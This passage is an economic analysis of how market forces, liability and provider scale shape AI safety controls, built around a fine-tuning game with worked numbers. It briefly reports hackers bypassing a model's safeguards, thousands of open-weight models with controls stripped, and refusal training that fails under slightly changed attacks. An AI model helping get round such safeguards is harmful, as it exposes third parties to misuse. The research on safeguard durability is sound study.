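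Later events also count against a lasting reward. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* that Anthropic still led in July, by almost 44% to about 40%, but that OpenAI was growing faster during the third quarter. Kharazian linked OpenAI's recovery to products that developers liked, and thought the cost of Anthropic's Fable model and its strict data-storage rules had held Anthropic back. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum*, likewise found that Fable 5 had won less business than expected. OpenAI had not given up its Pentagon deal, so any firms that had avoided it on principle were too few to stop its recovery or had forgotten their objection.

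Ramp's figures also leave out large corporations that use other expense systems. The subscription figures miss most of what companies spend on AI, because companies pay for much of it by the amount of text they process. Firms can also subscribe to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Nearly 56% of Ramp's customers paid for some AI service in July, so if the two providers' shares refer to the same group of customers, at least 28% of Ramp's customers paid both (44 + 40 − 56). OpenAI's share hardly changed in May, when Anthropic overtook it, which suggests that most of Anthropic's new customers had not dropped OpenAI.

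A better test would compare firms that write a lot of software with firms that write none. If Anthropic's growth in March was just as strong among firms with no use for a programming tool, the refusal or the publicity around it would be a more likely cause. The totals support only the narrower conclusion that Anthropic could refuse a very powerful customer without a net loss of other business customers.

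### One model, two sets of restrictions

Anthropic still sells one underlying model in two versions, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so that customers with a good reason can get fewer restrictions. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Fable is generally available with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

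Approved access can reduce false alarms. Suppose half of the 9,999 harmless requests that the strict classifier blocked came from security firms and medical laboratories. If the provider verifies these customers and gives them the less restricted version, it avoids about 5,000 mistaken refusals. It can keep the strict classifier for everyone else and still stop the 95 dangerous requests, as long as the checks work. The provider also keeps customers who might otherwise have gone to a more permissive rival.

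Anthropic had begun with a narrower scheme, Project Glasswing, which it announced in April 2026 to offer Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. It later gave government partners access. The National Security Agency and NASA reportedly started using the model in April, while the government was still defending its ban in court.

Some customers will find it harder to get approval than others. A hospital laboratory can prove what it is, but an independent security researcher may have no employer to vouch for her, and a crime novelist has no professional certificate to show. Checking applicants also costs money, which favours large organisations. Approval bases trust on the customer rather than the request, so a stolen account or a dishonest employee can do more damage. Anthropic couldn't see what its approved customer asked Claude Gov.

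The arrangement also depends on the safeguards that separate the public version from the restricted one. In June 2026, three days after the public release of Fable 5, the government told Anthropic to keep non-Americans, including its own staff, away from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models. Hackers had reportedly bypassed Fable's safeguards and reached the abilities of Mythos, according to 董. In February, the same administration had demanded fewer restrictions for its own military.

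Approved access can satisfy a customer who wants exceptions for a particular kind of work. The Pentagon already had its own version of the model and objected to the two limits that remained, so approved access could not satisfy it.

### Making controls last

Approved access works only while the provider keeps the model's weights private, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its controls. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) reports 3,471 altered originals and 8,164 repackaged copies in a search of public repositories covering January 2024 to March 2026. It also reports 1,643 applications that used or recommended such models, and classes 25% of them as explicitly malicious and 75% as ambiguous because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. These counts measure how many models and applications are available, not how many people use them.

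Researchers have tried to train models so that their refusals survive later changes, but the results are fragile. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) retested two such defences and found that small changes to the test could make them fail. A developer that tries only a few kinds of attack may therefore think its safeguards are much stronger than they are.

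Filtering the training data has done better, because it leaves out the dangerous knowledge instead of teaching the model to withhold it. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models substantially resisted this, outperforming safeguards added after training by more than a factor of ten, and their unrelated abilities did not suffer. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool. They were also small by current standards, so the result may not fully apply to the largest models.

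Filtering training data is the most durable control, but it also limits researchers with a legitimate need for the removed material. A provider can quickly switch off a classifier for a vaccine laboratory. If the model never learned what the laboratory needs, though, the laboratory would have to supply the material itself or pay for further training.

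## How customers' demand reaches the provider

When a travel agency's chatbot invents a refund rule, the agency pays for the mistake, but the model's provider would have to pay for the training that prevents the next one. Customers' demand for safety therefore reaches the provider only if the provider can earn money by reducing the agency's losses. In the market Tsoy describes, a safer model is worth more to the agency, so the provider can charge a higher fee for it, even if the provider never pays for an accident.

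How much of the demand gets through, and who ends up doing the safety work, depends heavily on how many customers the provider has.

### The fine-tuning game

Economists would call this situation a game, because each player picks its best move given what the others will do. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) began this line of work with two players. A generalist develops a general-purpose model to some level of performance, and a specialist then improves it for one trade. They agree on how to split the revenue before either spends anything. In one illustration, the generalist gets 80% of the revenue. It brings the model to a performance of 21, and the specialist raises that to 25. If the product earns 25, the generalist receives 20 and the specialist 5.

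The revenue split determines who has a reason to improve the model. Suppose each player's costs rise with the square of the improvement it makes, and the specialist's costs are half the generalist's. If the generalist took all the revenue, it would develop the model to 0.5, the specialist would add nothing, and the generalist's profit would be 0.25. If it took two-thirds, it would develop the model to 0.33, the specialist would add another 0.33, and the generalist's profit would rise to 0.33. Even a generalist that can dictate terms therefore earns more by leaving the specialist a share.

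When there are many specialists, Laufer and colleagues divide them into contributors, who improve the model before selling it; free-riders, who sell it as it comes; and abstainers, who don't use it. A travel agency that puts a provider's chatbot on its website unchanged is a free-rider, and that may be the right choice for the agency.

The 2023 game is about performance. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) added safety and found that a weak legal minimum that applies only to specialists can make the product less safe. Tsoy's game also concerns safety, but it has several competing downstream firms, and the provider invests before bargaining rather than after.

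### Who pays for an accident

Tsoy assumes that the downstream firm bears the whole cost of an accident, and two rulings on chatbots fit this assumption. One is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by Canada's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada refused to refund the difference because its policy did not allow applications after travel. It argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada never disclosed what kind of chatbot it was, so it may not have used a pre-trained model.

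The second case is closer to Tsoy's assumption because it involved another firm. A German beauty clinic's AI chatbot falsely told visitors that the two doctors who ran the clinic were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The clinic said a contractor had built the chatbot and trained it using only the clinic's own accurate texts. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the clinic responsible anyway and threatened it with a fine of up to €250,000 for each further violation, according to the judgment published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW.

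By then the clinic had already fixed the problem by adding an instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, and a filter that removed the word from answers. The court took this as proof that the clinic had been in control of its chatbot. The fix is also a small example of a downstream firm investing in safety itself, which made only that clinic's chatbot safer.

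Providers are not completely protected from liability. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) notes that the Hamm ruling can be appealed and that people in the United States have sued AI companies over defamation and harm to mental health. A 2025 California law stops anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. Still, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) judges that product-liability rules reach model providers "only with difficulty" and warns that a party not exposed to losses will invest too little in preventing them.

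Tsoy's analysis suggests that which firm is liable matters less than one might expect. If the law moved half of the agency's accident costs to the provider, the provider would raise its fee to match, and safety investment and both firms' profits would stay the same. This applies only when existing costs move from one firm to the other. If the provider had to pay for harm that neither firm had paid for before, both would have more reason to prevent accidents, but the whole business would be less profitable, which lowers the return on making it safer. Either effect can be larger.

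### The four moves

The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then negotiates a fee with each agency separately. Each agency then decides how much safety training to add with its own data. Finally, the agencies compete for travellers by choosing how much to sell, and prices adjust until the market clears.

Tsoy measures safety investment in training examples, such as conversations in which a person has marked the correct answer. The provider's examples are general, whereas an agency's own come from its actual work and so teach its model more. An agency's accident cost per sale is

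b/(k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the number of examples from the provider and k is the number from the agency. The sum k + n^ρ is the agency's total safety. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks the provider's contribution because general examples carry over imperfectly.

Tsoy gives formulas without real-world figures, so the values below are only illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
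|---|---|---|
| m | Number of competing agencies | 4 to 80 |
| n | Provider's safety examples, where 1 means no spending beyond the baseline | The provider chooses |
| k | One agency's own safety examples | The agency chooses |
| ρ | How well the provider's examples carry over to an agency's work | 1/2 |
| β | How quickly accidents fall as total safety grows | 1 |
| bA | Profit an agency would lose to accidents if its total safety were only 1 | 100 |
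| λ and λ_p | Cost of one example to an agency and to the provider | 1 each |
| φ | Provider's share of the gain when it bargains | 1/2 |

A is the amount an agency's profit falls when its cost per sale rises by one unit, so bA converts accidents into lost profit. When ρ is 1/2, the provider needs 100 examples to match 10 of an agency's own. When β is 1, doubling total safety halves the cost of accidents.

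### How the provider gets paid for safety

Each agency bargains with the provider over the model's value to the agency. If they fail to agree, the agency goes back to working without the model and the provider loses one customer. Tsoy assumes that the two split the gain from a deal in fixed proportions, and that each pair takes all other deals as given.

Suppose a chatbot that never made mistakes would save an agency 100. The real one causes accidents that cost the agency 10, and the agency spends 9 on its own safety work, so the chatbot is worth 81 to it. The provider has half the bargaining power and gets 40.5 on top of its running costs. If the provider trains the model further and this saves the agency 1, the chatbot's value to the agency rises to 82 and the provider's share rises by 0.5 to 41, even though the provider would not have paid for the accidents itself.

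The other 0.5 goes to the agency, which contributed nothing to the extra training. The provider has already spent the money by the time they negotiate, and the agency bargains only over the model's current value. The provider therefore pays for all of its safety work but gets only part of the benefit.

### Who does the work

An agency adds examples until one more would cost as much as it saves. This gives it a target for total safety:

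k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

In the example, the target is the square root of 100, or 10. The agency subtracts what the provider has already contributed and makes up the rest:

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

If the provider does more, the agency does less by the same amount, until it does nothing. Total safety therefore stays the same as long as the agency is still contributing. A provider could announce a large safety programme and customers could respond by cutting their own, leaving travellers with the same number of accidents.

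The provider works out how agencies will respond before it invests. Its choice is

n* = max(1, min(n_b, n_s))

and with a flat subscription fee the two quantities in it are

n_s = (mφρλ/λ_p)^(1/(1−ρ))

n_b = (mφρβbA/λ_p)^(1/(1+ρβ))

While agencies still do some safety work, the provider's examples save them the cost of collecting their own. The provider can charge for part of that saving, and n_s is the number of examples beyond which another isn't worth its cost to the provider. Once agencies have stopped doing safety work, the provider's examples reduce accidents instead, and the limit becomes n_b. Both limits grow with the number of agencies, m, because each example helps every agency and the provider can charge each of them a little for it.

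With the values in the example, n_s is (m/4)² and n_b is (25m)^(2/3).

| Agencies | Provider's examples, n | Their worth to each agency, √n | Each agency's own examples, k | Total safety | Accident cost per agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 25 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 40 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 80 | 159 | 12.6 | 0 | 12.6 | 7.9 |

With four agencies, the provider adds nothing to the baseline and each agency does its own safety work, whereas with forty the provider does all of it. As the number of agencies grows from four to forty, the work shifts from the agencies to the provider, but the model that travellers talk to gets no safer. Total safety rises only after the agencies have stopped contributing.

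The work shifts to the provider because it collects each example only once, however many agencies use it. Forty agencies working separately would collect 9 examples each, or 360 in total. The provider gets the same result by collecting 99 more examples than the baseline, although each is less useful. With only four agencies, separate collection would take 36 examples, so it would be wasteful for the provider to collect 99.

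With eighty agencies, the provider increases the number of examples from 100 to 159, which costs it about 59. This lowers each agency's accident cost by about 2.1, or 165 for all eighty. The provider collects half of that, about 82, so it earns more than it spends. Travellers get a safer chatbot than any agency would have paid for on its own.

### Why the provider may do too little

Four agencies would do better if the provider collected 4 examples instead of 1. The provider's contribution to each agency would rise from 1 to 2, so each could collect one example fewer and save 1. Together they would save 4, and the extra training would cost only 3. But the provider would get back only 2, half of those savings, and lose 1 overall, so it still collects 1 example.

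The agencies could solve this by paying the provider directly for the extra training. If each contributed 0.75, they would cover the full cost and keep the rest of the saving. But agencies that negotiate their fees separately don't reach such an agreement. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem. A trade association could in principle collect the money, though it would have to deal with agencies that refused to join and used the safer model anyway.

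The formula for n_s does not contain b, the cost of accidents, so more demanding customers do not necessarily push the provider to build in controls. Suppose a scandal doubles what accidents cost each agency, so that bA rises from 100 to 200. With four agencies, each raises its total safety from 10 to 14.1 but does all the extra work itself, and the provider still adds nothing. With eighty, the provider was already doing everything, and it raises n from 159 to 252, which increases total safety from 12.6 to 15.9.

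In Tsoy's extension to unequal firms, a bank's high standards need not protect a small travel agency, although the argument for the market relied on that protection. As long as the bank still does some safety work of its own, having more to lose leads it to do more of that work, using its own data, and the agency doesn't benefit. The bank's higher standards improve the shared model only when the bank relies on the provider for all its safety work.

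Small customers may reach that point sooner because safety work is harder for them. If each example cost the four agencies 3 instead of 1, the provider would collect 9 examples and each agency would collect only about 2.8. Total safety would fall from 10 to 5.8. The provider does more because its customers would pay more to avoid the work, but its extra work doesn't make up for what they stop doing. An agency with no machine-learning staff may therefore get more of its safety from the provider and still have a less safe chatbot.

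### Competition among the customers

Competition gives each agency an extra reason to invest in safety. An agency with fewer accidents can charge less and take travellers from the others, so part of its gain is their loss. Tsoy uses γ, a number between 0 and 1, for how easily travellers replace one agency with another. With four agencies and γ at 1/2, the industry as a whole gains only half as much as an agency does when that agency lowers its costs. The agencies would choose total safety of about 7.1 if they maximised their combined profit, but they choose 10 when they compete.

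The best level of safety can be higher than the industry wants, because travellers benefit when lower costs reduce prices. Tsoy's measure of market welfare adds this benefit to the firms' profits. By that measure, with four agencies, the best level is about 10.6 if γ is 1/2 and about 9.5 if it is 0.8. Competition corrects for the agencies' disregard of travellers, but raises safety above the best level when travellers see little difference between agencies.

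Competition has the disadvantage of leaving each agency with less profit to protect. The table above holds bA at 100 as agencies join, which assumes that the market grows with them. If the market stays the same size, each agency sells less and has less to lose from accidents. With γ at 1/2, total safety then falls from 10 with the same four agencies to about 5.7 with forty, and is about 5.8 with eighty. The provider still takes over all the work, but collects only about 33 examples. New customers therefore make the model safer if they bring new business, but can make it less safe if they only split the existing business.

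The provider can also spend more than its customers would collectively choose. In the earlier example of a growing market with eighty agencies, and with γ still at 1/2, the agencies and the provider together would earn most with 100 examples, but the provider collects 159. Each agency will pay for a safer model partly to avoid falling behind the other seventy-nine, and the provider profits from this. If one also counts travellers' gains from lower prices, the best number is about 213. Whether the provider invests too little or too much can therefore depend on whose benefit is included.

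The subscription example somewhat overstates how well the market works, because it assumes a flat fee, while businesses pay for much of their AI by the amount of text they process. A per-token fee raises the cost of every sale, so the agency sells less and loses more than the provider gains. With forty agencies and γ at 1/2, a per-token fee reduces the provider's examples from 100 to about 59, and each agency adds 2.3 of its own to bring total safety back to 10. With eighty agencies, no agency makes up the difference, and total safety is 11.5 instead of 12.6.

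### What the agencies would have to know

The game assumes that everyone knows how often the model fails and what further training would achieve. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who build software on pre-trained models, surveyed 86 and compared their concerns with 874 recorded incidents. The developers generally knew well that AI could fail, but they often took inadequate precautions when preparing a project and choosing a model, partly because models were poorly documented. A provider can charge more for safety work only if customers notice it, and these developers often lacked the means to notice it when choosing a model.

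The firms also have to communicate well. In the game, an agency sees exactly what the provider has contributed and makes up the shortfall. Hopkins and colleagues point out that organisations in real supply chains communicate badly or not at all, and that a flaw in one model update can affect countless products built on it. If an agency overestimates the provider's work, it will do too little itself and total safety will fall, which cannot happen in the game.

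Tsoy also assumes that downstream work can only add to safety, but a firm that adapts a model can weaken the provider's safeguards. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* adds that such a firm can create risks just by making the model more capable. For example, an agency that trains its chatbot to sell harder might undo some of the training that made it honest. The provider's contribution would then be worth less than n^ρ, and the agency might not realise this.

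### Which harms count

A perfectly trained model, in Tsoy's sense, is one that minimises the downstream firm's costs. It refuses neither too much nor too little for that firm, so further safety training never makes it less useful. This definition avoids the conflict between safety and usefulness that frustrates nurses and security researchers, but it also defines safety by the firm's priorities. Harm to other people matters only if it also hurts the firm through lost sales, fines or a damaged reputation.

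Tsoy's main measure of welfare counts firms' profits and what consumers get for their money, but leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. An extension includes this harm. Safer training prevents some accidents, but it also lowers costs, so firms sell more, and some accidents will happen however well anyone trains the model. If those unavoidable accidents are serious enough, the best level of safety training can be lower than under the main measure, because the extra sales would expose more people to them.

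The main measure also omits harm to outsiders, such as the pensioner whom a swindler cheats using the same model. In another extension, Tsoy allows for several kinds of accident and finds that firms decide on each kind separately. Suppose the agencies lose nothing when the model helps swindlers, so b is zero for this kind of accident. Then k_m and n_b are also zero, no agency collects examples, and the provider stays at the baseline however many customers it has. The pensioner gets some protection only if training against something the agencies do care about also makes the model less useful to swindlers. The extension doesn't include such overlap, although the case for the market depends on it.

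The game doesn't cover catastrophes. Tsoy considers smaller errors, which become predictably rarer as training data grows, and assumes that accident costs and savings from AI are both small compared with firms' profit margins. This description fits a refund mistake but not help with a biological weapon. Bargaining over fees also couldn't pass on the full cost of a catastrophe, because an agency can't lose more than it owns.

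### More than one provider

The game has a single provider, whereas real customers can choose between several. Tsoy argues that an agency with another possible supplier can bargain for a lower fee, but that an extra safety example is still worth the same to it, so the provider's best investment does not change. This argument requires switching to be costly, for example because the agency has built software around one model. Otherwise, providers would undercut each other until none made any profit.

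An agency that used an open-weight model with only the baseline safety training would have to collect all its extra examples itself. In the market with eighty agencies, it would collect 9, for a total of 10, while customers of the hosted model would get 12.6 without collecting any themselves.

Tsoy's conclusion that the number of providers makes little difference also seems to hold only if the number of customers per provider stays the same. In the example, if eighty agencies split equally between two providers, each provider would have only forty customers to collect from and would stop at 100 examples instead of 159. Total safety would fall back to 10, and every traveller would have a less safe chatbot, even though the two providers together would spend 198 on safety training, compared with 158 for the single provider.

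## How scale and concentration shape built-in controls

Fewer, larger providers can mean better controls, because each has more customers to pay for its safety training. But customers of a very large provider may have nowhere else to go, and the provider then has less reason to please them.

### Why so few firms lead

Most of the cost of supplying a model comes before it has any customers. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, list computing power, data and skilled staff among these fixed costs, and contrast them with the low cost of answering one more question. A provider's average cost falls as it grows, so a newcomer has to win many customers quickly to match its prices. One firm can also make several products more cheaply than separate firms could (economies of scope), because the same model needs only minor changes to plan a holiday or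 find errors in a program. Vipra and Korinek conclude that the market for the most advanced models tends towards natural monopoly, in which a single firm could serve everyone at the lowest cost.

Training has become much more expensive since they wrote. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts estimates by the research group Epoch AI up to July 2026, which put the most expensive training run at hundreds of millions of dollars. That is about ten times the cost of GPT-4's in 2023, counting only each run's share of the hardware cost. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

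The final training run is also a small part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million on the final training of models it released. Most of the rest went on experiments and other research. A competitor that learns which experiments worked could get similar results for a fraction of the cost, so following the leaders is much cheaper than overtaking them. Vipra and Korinek likewise expected intense competition just behind the most advanced models, where suitable chips and engineers are easier to find.

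Serving customers has cost more than the argument for natural monopoly suggests. Anthropic's stock-market filing shows $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Whatever part of this was spent answering customers' requests grows with the number of requests, so it gives a large provider less of an advantage.

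Even so, a few firms receive most of what businesses spend on using AI. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 69% of this spending, up from 50% a year earlier. Of the money businesses paid to connect their own software to models, Anthropic received 55%, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%.

It is less clear which of them leads. In a survey of 100 technology chiefs by a16z, another venture-capital firm, OpenAI had about 56% of large companies' spending on models, and respondents expected Anthropic's share to be 18% in 2026, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. The a16z and Menlo surveys cover different firms and kinds of spending, and Menlo has invested in Anthropic. But the lead has changed over time too. In Menlo Ventures' *Change in Enterprise LLM API Market Share*, OpenAI's share fell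 from 50% to 25% in about two years. In October 2026, 6.3% of the firms in Ramp's spending data were customers of SpaceXAI, a newer competitor, up 2.2 percentage points in a month, as Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. The market looks more like a small group of rivals than a monopoly.

### What a control costs per customer

Suppose a control costs $50 million to develop and nothing to supply. A provider with 100 million customers can pay for it by charging each one 50 cents, while a provider with one million customers would have to charge $50. The $50 million is about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026, but it could be a start-up's whole research budget.

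Customers don't pay equal amounts. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. If the provider with one million customers spread the $50 million in the same way, its 10,000 largest customers would pay $4,000 each and the other 990,000 about $10 each. The largest customers would therefore pay for most of a control that smaller ones also get.

But this also gives the bigger firms most of the influence over what the provider builds. Kharazian describes the top 1% as largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. A provider risks most of its revenue if it neglects a control these companies want, but earns little from adding a control that only travel agencies want.

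Some controls have a running cost per customer that doesn't fall much with scale. A classifier, for example, has to check every message. Suppose the $50 million control is a classifier that also costs $1 a year per customer to run. In the first year, the large provider pays $1.50 per customer and the small one pays $51. The large provider still has a huge advantage, but most of its cost is for running the classifier, and further growth can't bring the total below $1. Scale therefore lowers the cost per customer most for controls that a provider builds into the model.

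### More to lose, or less to fear

A large provider can afford to spend more on safety and may also have more reason to do so. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Safety vs. Performance*, expect the public to discover more of a large company's safety failures because so many people use its model. They add that some rules set stricter requirements for companies that train with a lot of computing power. If a scandal put people off AI altogether, a provider with most of the market would also lose more than one with a tenth of it. A provider with few rivals can spend longer testing its models. Vipra and Korinek warn that competition may lead developers to skimp on safety research and release models too soon.

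The same paper gives reasons to expect the opposite. Customers with little choice can't easily punish a poor product, so the provider has less reason to invest in quality, including privacy safeguards. The provider can spend its profits on lobbying against safety rules, or on developing more powerful and more dangerous models sooner. Concentration also makes a flaw in a model more harmful, because more products share it.

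Much depends on how easily customers can leave their supplier. Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, describe how Google, Microsoft and other technology companies came to control several connected markets, where more users bring more data, which attracts still more users. A firm may find it difficult to change models if the company that supplies its model also provides its email, documents and cloud storage.

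For now, many businesses can and do switch models. In a 2024 Menlo survey quoted by Willison (2024), the most common reason organisations gave for switching was security and safety (46%), just ahead of price (44%) and performance (42%). That category combined the customer's own security with safety in general, so it doesn't show that anybody switched to protect third parties. More recently, The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reported that Anthropic was taking a hard line on discounts, which gave OpenAI a chance to offer better terms. Anthropic evidently has some power over prices, but its customers can turn to OpenAI instead.

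This may change as firms use one provider's tools to build AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports an August survey in which 52 of the 75 firms using OpenAI's agent tools had made them their main platform, as had 17 of the 45 firms using Anthropic's. A firm that has built its agents around one set of tools would have to rebuild some of those agents to switch providers.

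### The customer who sets the standard

A monopolist may study its customers closely and still respond to the wrong ones. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1975 that a monopolist charging everyone the same price chooses quality to suit the marginal buyer, who is only just willing to buy. When the monopolist improves the product, it can raise the price only by what that buyer would pay for the improvement, or the buyer will leave. But the benefit to society depends on what the improvement is worth to the average buyer.

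Suppose a provider sells its model to 10 hospitals, which would each pay $200, and 90 travel agencies, which would each pay $100. It earns most by charging everyone $100. An extra control would cost the provider $500 and be worth $50 to each hospital but only $2 to each agency. Together the customers would gain $680, an average of $6.80 each, so the control is worth more than it costs. But the provider can raise its price by only $2 before it loses the agencies. That would bring in only $200 more, which doesn't cover the $500, so the provider doesn't build the control.

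A provider may also build a control that costs more than it is worth to customers. Suppose the hospitals already had a similar control of their own and each agency valued this one at $8. Customers would gain $720 in total, but the provider could raise its price by $8 for all 100 customers and earn an extra $800. It would then build the control even if doing so cost $750.

Spence's result weakens when the provider can charge customers different prices, as large AI providers do when they negotiate contracts or sell separate versions. If the provider in the first example bargained with each customer and got half of what the control was worth, as in Tsoy's game, it would collect $340, which is more than $200 but less than the cost.

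Competition changes which customer is marginal. A monopolist's marginal customer might otherwise do without AI, while a competing provider's may otherwise buy another model. Competition will improve controls if the second customer cares more about safety than the first, but it will weaken them if that customer is, for example, a nurse tired of refusals. Third parties, such as a pensioner targeted by a swindler, have no influence in either case.

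### How a less careful newcomer catches up

If a leading provider accepts stricter controls than its rivals, they may find it easier to compete. Jagadeesan and colleagues calculate how much data a newcomer needs to match an established company that the public holds to a higher safety standard.

Their model uses linear regression, which makes predictions by giving each input a weight. One set of weights gives the most useful answers and another gives the safest. Each company has a number of unlabelled training examples. It labels some with the most useful answer and the rest with the safest, then fits a single set of weights to all of them. Labelling more of them with the safest answer makes the fitted model safer but less useful.

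A company suffers reputational damage if its model's safety violations exceed a limit, and the incumbent's limit is stricter than the newcomer's. Each company makes its model as useful as it can within its limit, and every user picks the more useful model. The market-entry threshold is the smallest number of examples the newcomer needs to match the incumbent's usefulness without damaging its own reputation.

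Suppose the incumbent has unlimited data and a safety limit that forces it to label 20% of its examples for safety. These labels pull its answers away from the most useful ones, and no amount of data can correct this. If a model trained only for safety has a usefulness error of 1, the incumbent's error is 0.2², or 0.04. A newcomer with no safety limit can label everything for usefulness, so its error keeps falling in proportion to N^(−ν), where N is the number of examples and ν is about 0.34 for language models. If the constants in the formula are all 1, the newcomer needs about 13,000 examples to match the incumbent.

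The 13,000 figure has no real-world meaning, but changing the limit shows that a stricter standard for the incumbent alone makes entry much easier. If the public tolerated more violations and the incumbent had to label only 10% for safety, its error would fall to 0.01, and the newcomer would need about 59 times as much data.

When the incumbent's data is limited, the newcomer's threshold scales as a power of the incumbent's data. The exponent falls from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0 as that data increases. The table continues the example in which the incumbent labels 20% for safety, under the assumption that the most useful weights and the safest weights are unrelated.

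| Incumbent's examples | Exponent | Examples the newcomer needs | If the incumbent's data doubles within this range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | The newcomer needs twice as many |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | About 580 | The newcomer needs 1.7 times as many |
| 10,000 | 0.75 | About 3,200 | The newcomer needs 1.7 times as many |
| 100,000 | 0 | About 13,000 | The newcomer needs no more |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | About 13,000 | The newcomer needs no more |

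When data is scarce, both models perform poorly because of the shortage, and the incumbent's safety labels hardly matter. As its data grows, the incumbent has to keep its model from fitting the safety labels too closely, so the model learns less from each new example than the newcomer's does. Eventually almost all of the incumbent's remaining error comes from the safety labels, and more data barely helps.

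The newcomer can have its own safety limit, as long as it is weaker than the incumbent's. If the incumbent has unlimited data, the amount of data the newcomer needs to compete grows about 8-fold each time the gap halves between how useful the two companies could ultimately be, and about 15-fold or more when the gap is small. If both companies had the same limit, no finite amount of data would be enough, so equal standards would protect the incumbent's position as well as safety.

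A standard that only the leading firms uphold therefore gives other firms an advantage, which grows the more the standard reduces a model's usefulness. Jagadeesan and colleagues call the result "a race to the bottom for safety", though they also see a benefit in more competition. Leading firms seem aware of the problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the company's filing to mean that it will slow the development of more capable models only together with the rest of the industry.

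The result assumes that users care only about performance. A bank that wants a model to keep secrets will count that control as part of performance, so a newcomer without it would be at a disadvantage. The argument is strongest for controls that customers find annoying or don't value, including many that protect third parties. It is weaker for controls that barely reduce usefulness, such as a classifier that rarely blocks harmless requests. The analysis also stops when the newcomer enters the market. If the newcomer then grows large, the public may start to hold it to the stricter standard too.

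### Open-weight models outside the standard

Many open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which need not follow a standard set by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Users can also remove controls from open-weight models they download, as thousands of altered copies show. How much this limits that standard depends partly on how many people use these models.

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 open-weight language models, mostly through downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. By March 2026, people had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times, American ones 723 million times and European ones 163 million times. Chinese models had overtaken American ones only in summer 2025. Alibaba's Qwen family alone accounted for 942 million downloads. In February 2026, developers based 70% of new adaptations on Chinese models.

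Downloads are a poor measure of use. Automated software tests can download the same small model repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once may use it for millions of customers. About three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Lambert and Brand also looked at text processed through OpenRouter, where the Chinese share rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. But this share covers only the most popular open-weight models, so it does not show how much business the hosted providers lost.

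According to newer figures from Menlo, open models processed 19% of the text that American businesses put through AI in September 2026, up from 11% a year earlier, but their share of spending on models fell from 6% to 4%. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese-language article on Menlo's report, gives the average price of a million tokens as $0.13 for open models and about $0.70 for closed ones. Open models earn very little because they handle about a fifth of the use and charge less than a fifth of the price. The figures draw on a survey of nearly 400 business decision-makers.

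Chinese models accounted for 89% of American businesses' spending on open models. Moonshot AI's Kimi accounted for 61%, DeepSeek for 15%, and Qwen, the leader in downloads, for only 3%. Meta's Llama, the most popular American open model, accounted for 7%. Chinese models made up only about 3.6% of these businesses' total spending on open and closed models.

For accidental harm, such as a chatbot inventing a refund rule, the leading providers' share of use is a reasonable guide to how far their controls reach. Closed models still handle about four-fifths of American businesses' use, and most spending on them goes to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The open models that handle the rest can have controls too.

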